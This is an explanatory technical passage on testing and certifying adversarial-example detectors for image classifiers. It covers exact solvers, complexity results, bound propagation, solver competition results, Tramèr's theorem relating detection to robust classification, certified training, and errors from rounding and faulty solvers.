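Proofs can also depend on an attack once someone turns them into a percentage. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* rely on the fact that a small change cannot push an input far past a class boundary. If a known limit on the network ensures that a change within a given radius shifts the gap between two classes' scores by at most 1.5, the detector flags every input whose gap is 1.5 or less. It then catches every adversarial example made within that radius from a correctly classified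 input, whatever the attack.

For ordinary networks, the known limits are too loose to be useful. The detectors instead estimate a limit near each input, and their guarantee covers only inputs for which the estimate is high enough. On CIFAR-10, they flagged all the adversarial examples in the test, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them. Each guarantee holds however the input was made, but the percentages depend on the attacks that produced the test examples. A different attack might produce more examples that the guarantee doesn't cover.

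## Detectors too large for exact search

Joosse's largest query had 96 ReLUs, and none of his queries took longer than a minute. Many detectors, and the classifiers they protect, have thousands or millions of units, so an exact search of the whole allowed set may run for days without an answer. A tester can still prove some results with approximate bounds, estimate others with attacks, or check whether a detector's published scores are consistent with the best results for classifiers.

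### Why the running time grows

Katz and colleagues had proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved the same for the narrower task of finding an adversarial example near a given input. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of its clauses, such as "a or b or not c".

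In one such translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause above fails and 0 if it holds. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero forces each input x to be exactly 0 or 1. A set of inputs that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle, so a solver that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every such puzzle, and no known method is.

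Adding a detector doesn't make the problem easier, because the original problem is the special case in which the detector never flags anything. If the detector runs quickly, adding it doesn't move the problem to a harder complexity class either, because checking a proposed close false negative takes one run of each network.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and some large networks are easy to verify. The difficulty depends largely on the number of undecided ReLUs, which are active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs without changing its outputs. This makes the network's properties harder to prove.

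Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, compared the timeouts of five solvers with the share of undecided ReLUs and four other quantities. One of these is the effective number of inputs that affect the gap between the correct logit and its nearest rival:

(Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the slope of the gap with respect to input i. For an MNIST image, this is 1 if a single pixel matters and 784 if all pixels matter equally. Troxell and colleagues average it over sampled points in the allowed set. When it was small, the share of undecided ReLUs had little effect on the timeout rate. A likely reason is that the solver can then divide up the ranges of a few important inputs instead of splitting ReLUs.

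For a given network, a larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and usually makes the proof slower. But a network trained to withstand perturbations within a large radius can be easier to verify at that radius than another network is at a smaller one.

### What solvers could handle in 2026

The 2026 solver competition tested thirteen tools on 3,618 queries across 553 networks, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes per query. The table shows the range of network sizes.

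| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 seconds |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

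Solvers can do less with a detector than the parameter counts suggest. Some VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change. An image generator in the competition has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

Results on two older competition benchmarks give a rough idea of how many queries solvers can settle. Troxell and colleagues ran five solvers with 360 seconds per query and no graphics processor. Each solver settled between 35 and 47 of the 90 queries about fully connected MNIST classifiers, and between 3 and 20 of the 30 queries about small convolutional networks. Marabou, the solver Joosse used, did best on the convolutional networks and settled 38 of the MNIST queries. Tools designed for graphics processors, such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition,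 would probably have done better with one.

The other results come from six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, which Ladner and colleagues include as a new benchmark. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (4.99%).

| Data and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
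| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These figures also set an upper limit on v, the share of images with a close false negative, for any detector attached to these classifiers. For the wide network at 2/255, between 25.4% and 39.7% of images have a misclassified input in their allowed set, so v cannot exceed 39.7%. A tester needs queries that include the detector to find out how far below 39.7% v is.

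### Which detectors fit into a query

An exact search with linear conditions and ReLUs works for some detector designs but not for others:

| Detector | What the query has to express | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule or ReLU network | Weighted sums and ReLUs | Yes |
| Reconstruction error in L1, with a ReLU network | Absolute values | Yes, but with an extra ReLU per pixel |
| Mahalanobis distance | Squares | No |
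| Density estimate with Gaussian curves | Exponentials | No |
| Random noise, or units switched off at random | Random draws | Only for one fixed set of draws |
| Search around each input | A statement about all neighbours of the altered input | No |

If the detector has two outputs, the query can express a threshold on its probability as a linear condition on the two logits. For example, softmax gives "adversarial" at least 90% exactly when its logit exceeds the other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Feature squeezing is harder to encode because it compares the full softmax outputs for two versions of an image.

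Several current tools accept functions other than ReLUs. α,β-CROWN handles sigmoids and trigonometric functions, and PyRAT handles softmax and rounding down. These tools bound each function with simpler ones and split the set of allowed inputs into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose.

The first version of the competition's query language was also an obstacle because it could not describe a property that involved several networks. Anyone testing a detector had to merge it with the classifier into a single network. Version 2.0, new in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear operations in one query. Most tools could read most of the new files, and they fell back on the old version when a file contained something they did not support.

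Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack is a detector that flags an input if it finds another input within a set radius that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker turns a correctly classified x into a misclassified x′ within the radius. Then x is also within the radius of x′ and has a different label, so an exact search around x′ will find a differently labelled input and Counter-Attack will flag x′. Counter-Attack therefore has no close false negatives around correctly classified inputs, and no separate test is needed to show this.

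To keep the guarantee, Counter-Attack must run an exact search every time the system is used and flag every normal input that has a differently labelled neighbour. In the two-coordinate example, with a radius of 0.2, it flags seven of the eight normal inputs. Replacing the exact search with an ordinary attack makes Counter-Attack faster but removes the guarantee, because the attack may miss such a neighbour.

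An attacker allowed a larger radius may still fool Counter-Attack, but must find a misclassified input whose neighbours all get the same wrong label. Even checking one candidate takes an exact search. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such an input belongs to a class of problems that most researchers believe is harder than NP.

### Proving a result from bounds

Bound-based methods calculate limits on a network's outputs over the whole allowed set of inputs without finding the exact range. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and computes lower and upper bounds on every unit, one layer at a time. If the lower bound on the correct logit is above the upper bound on every other logit, no adversarial example exists in that set.

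The intervals are often too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit outputs ReLU(x), another outputs ReLU(x − 0.2), and the network returns the first minus the second. The result is always 0.2. Interval propagation bounds the first unit between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4, so it bounds the difference only between 0 and 0.4. This interval is too wide because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

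Tools such as α,β-CROWN keep this information by bounding each unit with a linear formula in the inputs. Here the formulas are x and x − 0.2, and subtracting them gives exactly 0.2. The bounds are still imprecise for an undecided ReLU. If its input a lies between −1 and 3, the line 0.75 · (a + 1) is an upper bound on its output. At a = 1, the bound is 1.5 and the true output is 1. If the proof fails, the tool can split the ReLU into its two cases, as Reluplex does.

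With a detector, it would be enough to show that the classifier is right on the whole allowed set or that the detector flags all of it. But neither may be true of a detector that works well. The two-coordinate example with a threshold of 0.95 shows how to combine the bounds. Write s for the sum of the coordinates. For an input of class A, the classifier is right while 1 − s is at least 0, and the detector flags the input if s − 0.95 is above 0. A close false negative needs 1 − s below 0 and s − 0.95 no greater than 0, so the total of the two would have to be negative. The total is

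(1 − s) + (s − 0.95) = 0.05

everywhere, so no close false negative exists for any class A input at any radius.

Separate intervals would have missed this. Around (0.4, 0.4), s can be anything from 0.4 to 1.2, so 1 − s can be as low as −0.2 and s − 0.95 as low as −0.55. These minimums add up to −0.75, but no single input reaches both. With linear formulas, s cancels out when the terms are added. For other networks, a tool can try different positive weights on the two terms, and any that keep the total above zero prove the result. The weights that gave an adaptive attack no direction to follow can therefore still produce a proof.

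### Estimating the distance with attacks

When proofs take too long, attacks can give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi measured how accurate these bounds are for classifiers without detectors. They ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and plain random noise, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. A solver then looked for the true minimum L∞ distance.

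The attack pool overestimated the average distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, or by 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. The fast runs took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the full experiment with the solver took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The errors were regular enough that a straight-line formula could predict the true distance well from the pool's distance. A pool of three attacks predicted it almost as well, and leaving out FGSM and random noise made hardly any difference.

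This is better than the single attack that Carlini and colleagues compared with a solver in 2017. On the runs that finished, that attack's average distance was about 11% too large. For a classifier like these, a pooled test at a fixed radius would miss an adversarial example mainly on images whose true distance is just below the radius.

But the averages leave out the images for which the solver could not establish the minimum, 11.95% on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. If attacks also perform worse on these images, the true errors are larger. The networks were also small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was at most 56%.

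Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not hold for models with other defences. A detector could be one such defence, because their attacks look for the nearest misclassified input, which the detector may flag. Suppose a different detector in the two-coordinate example flags only sums from 1 to 1.1. The input (0.4, 0.4) needs a change of just over 0.1 per coordinate to fool the classifier, but just over 0.15 to also pass the detector. An attack on the classifier alone would report about 0.1, which is too small, so its distance would no longer be a reliable upper estimate.

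Adaptive attacks avoid that error, but with a badly chosen loss they can miss an adversarial input that evades the detector, as the weighted total did in the two-coordinate example. Correcting the pool's distances with the straight-line formula would not solve this, because that formula comes from classifiers without detectors. A tester could fit a new formula on classifier-detector pairs small enough for a solver, but it might not apply to larger systems.

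### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A theorem by Florian Tramèr lets evaluators judge a detector's results without running an attack or a solver on it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. The resulting classifier is very slow, and it cannot reject inputs, so it has to classify every altered input correctly.

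The construction treats the original classifier and detector as one system that returns either a class or a rejection. Given a possibly altered input x′, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x′. If it returns a class, give that class as the answer.
2. If it rejects x′, search for any input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and give that input's class as the answer.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

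Suppose the system is robust for a normal input x, meaning that it accepts x with the right class and accepts nothing within ε of x with a wrong one. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get x′. If the system accepts x′, it gives the right class. If it rejects x′, the search must find an accepted input within ε/2 of x′, because x is one. Any input the search returns is at most ε from x, so its class is also right.

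In a simple example, inputs lie on a number line, with a normal input of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. The original classifier outputs A up to 0.2 and B above that, and the detector flags everything from 0.2 to 0.8. Together they are robust at a distance of 0.8 for both inputs. An attacker moves the class A input to 0.35, which the original classifier labels B and the detector flags. The new classifier searches within 0.4 of that point, from −0.05 to 0.75. The only inputs in that range that the detector doesn't flag are below 0.2, so the new classifier correctly outputs A. It withstands changes of up to 0.4 to the class A input, compared with 0.2 for the original classifier.

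Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 of it gets a different class. If the detector accepts an input x′ that is within ε of the original x but gets the wrong class, then everything within ε/2 of x′ gets that same wrong class. This includes the point halfway between x and x′, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust at x. Such a halfway point always exists under the L1, L2 and L∞ distances.

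Unlike Counter-Attack, this detector needs to check only half the attacker's radius. In the two-coordinate example, with an attacker's radius of 0.2, it flags four of the eight normal inputs instead of seven. Its robust risk, which counts normal inputs that are flagged or have a close false negative, is 50%, because the four flagged inputs are also the four with close false negatives.

### Fourteen published detectors

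Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust risk, so he estimated an upper limit from their other figures:

robust risk ≤ error rate on normal inputs + false positive rate + false negative rate.

One detector on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 19% against changes of up to 4 in L2. Its robust risk would then be at most the sum of these rates, 44%, and its robust accuracy at least 56%. The theorem implies that someone could build a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy against changes of up to 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

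For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one result implied a classifier better than the best then known. Five of the 14 have appeared earlier in other tests:

| Detector | Test | Detector's robust accuracy, at least | Best known classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 radius 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10, L2 radius 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ radius 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
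| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 radius 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Noise test on the logits | CIFAR-10, L∞ radius 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of them had tested only fixed attacks, so their false negative rates were weak evidence about the worst case. Some results also fail a simpler check. One paper reported at most 5% false negatives for an MNIST detector under L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace the image with one of a different digit.

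The implied classifier is allowed unlimited computing time, and Tramèr accepts that this could in principle let it beat practical classifiers. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks where extra computation helps. But he argues that current classifiers lack training data more than computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and accuracy falls only on new images. The theorem's construction uses its extra time only when it classifies an input, so it cannot make up for a shortage of data during training. This evidence is not a proof, so a surprising result could still be correct.

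The check also depends indirectly on attacks, because researchers measured the comparison classifiers' robust accuracy with PGD and similar methods. Their true robust accuracy may be lower, which would make the detectors' results look even less likely.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. The noise test on the logits was one of the two detectors that passed, although Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it with an adaptive attack. Joosse's best detector would pass too. It had almost no false alarms and missed almost no FGSM examples, and the classifier's error was 4.3%. Together, these results imply a classifier with about 96% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.05. That looks like a modest claim, because an MNIST classifier in Tramèr's comparison already had 94% at 0.25, five times that radius. Yet the solver reported a close false negative for every image it checked.

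### Detectors with certified error rates

A proof removes the doubt about whether the attacks used in testing were too weak, and the published proofs closely match the theorem. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues published a detector for CIFAR-10 with a certified limit on its robust risk. According to *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, its certified robust accuracy was 37% for an L∞ radius of 8/255 and 32% for 16/255. The remaining 63% and 68% include normal images that the system misclassified or rejected, and images that the method could not prove safe.

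The best certified classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had no detector, and its robust accuracy was 39% against perturbations of 4/255 and 33% against perturbations of 8/255. By the reverse theorem, it could be converted into slow detectors with robust accuracy of at least 39% at 8/255 and 33% at 16/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector was slightly below both figures, but it was fast enough to use.

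In the competition's new benchmark for 2026, the standard CIFAR-10 network had a proven robust accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. By the same calculation, a detector that accepts an image only after proving that no change of up to 8/255 alters its class would have at least 35.49% robust accuracy at 16/255, more than the 32% from 2021. Likewise, the proven 66.04% at 2/255 implies at least 66.04% at 4/255. These detectors might need up to 1,000 seconds per image. Using quick bounds alone would save time but reject more normal images, because a failed proof counts as a rejection.

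Networks like these are usually provably robust because of how they were trained. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower its loss on each image. Certified training instead uses interval bounds to calculate the worst loss that any input in the allowed set might cause, and lowers that. This narrows the intervals, which makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy on normal images. Tighter bounds have given worse results in training, possibly because they make the loss harder to minimise.

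*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines interval bounds with a teacher network already trained on adversarial examples. The new network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, while the interval bounds keep its robustness provable. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a method that copies the teacher's hidden-layer values. The paper covers only classifiers, but a higher certified accuracy at one radius also guarantees a better detector at twice that radius.

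No such method achieves a certified error close to the error rates in ordinary detector tests. A detector paper may report catching 95% or 99% of adversarial examples, while the best of these methods leaves about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images uncertified at 16/255. The gap comes partly from these networks' low accuracy on normal images, partly from loose bounds, and partly from attacks that the ordinary tests leave out.

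### Rounding and faulty solvers

Rounding can make a deployed network violate a property that a correct proof guarantees, partly because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. The order can depend on the software library, the processor and the number of images processed at once.

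Szász and colleagues proved that a solver's bounds can be correct for a network's exact output and still exclude the deployed network's output. Running the solver in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. They found one case in which interval bounds are reliable, where the deployed network always performs its additions in the same known order and the solver follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

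For an ordinary detector, a tester can allow for rounding with a safety margin. If the detector flags scores above 0.5, the tester could search for misclassified inputs with scores up to 0.501. A proof that none exist still holds if rounding shifts the score by less than 0.001. The classifier's logits need a similar margin, and someone has to bound the rounding errors.

Solvers also contain ordinary programming errors. Troxell and colleagues tested five solvers on 225 queries known from mathematical proofs to have no adversarial example. One type of query uses pairs of units that receive the same value s and add different constants to it, giving ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b larger than c. The difference cannot be negative, but a solver that bounds the two units separately may fail to prove this. Each solver settled 31 to 36 of the 46 queries of this type.

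Several solvers wrongly reported adversarial examples on some of the 225 queries. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for instance when the radius was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A tester can catch such an error by checking the reported input.

A wrong claim that no adversarial example exists is more dangerous, and Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that caused this error. One popular solver mishandled conditions joined by "or" and reported no adversarial examples in separate queries where they did exist. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A close false negative query contains such a condition if it asks for any of nine wrong classes at once, but Joosse's nine separate copies avoid the condition.

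Some tools report that no adversarial example exists even though they have not proved it. SobolBox, which took part in the 2026 competition, samples inputs and then searches near those with the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can answer that none exists, though its developer acknowledges that this is not a guarantee. Running such a tool on a detector only tests the detector against one more attack.
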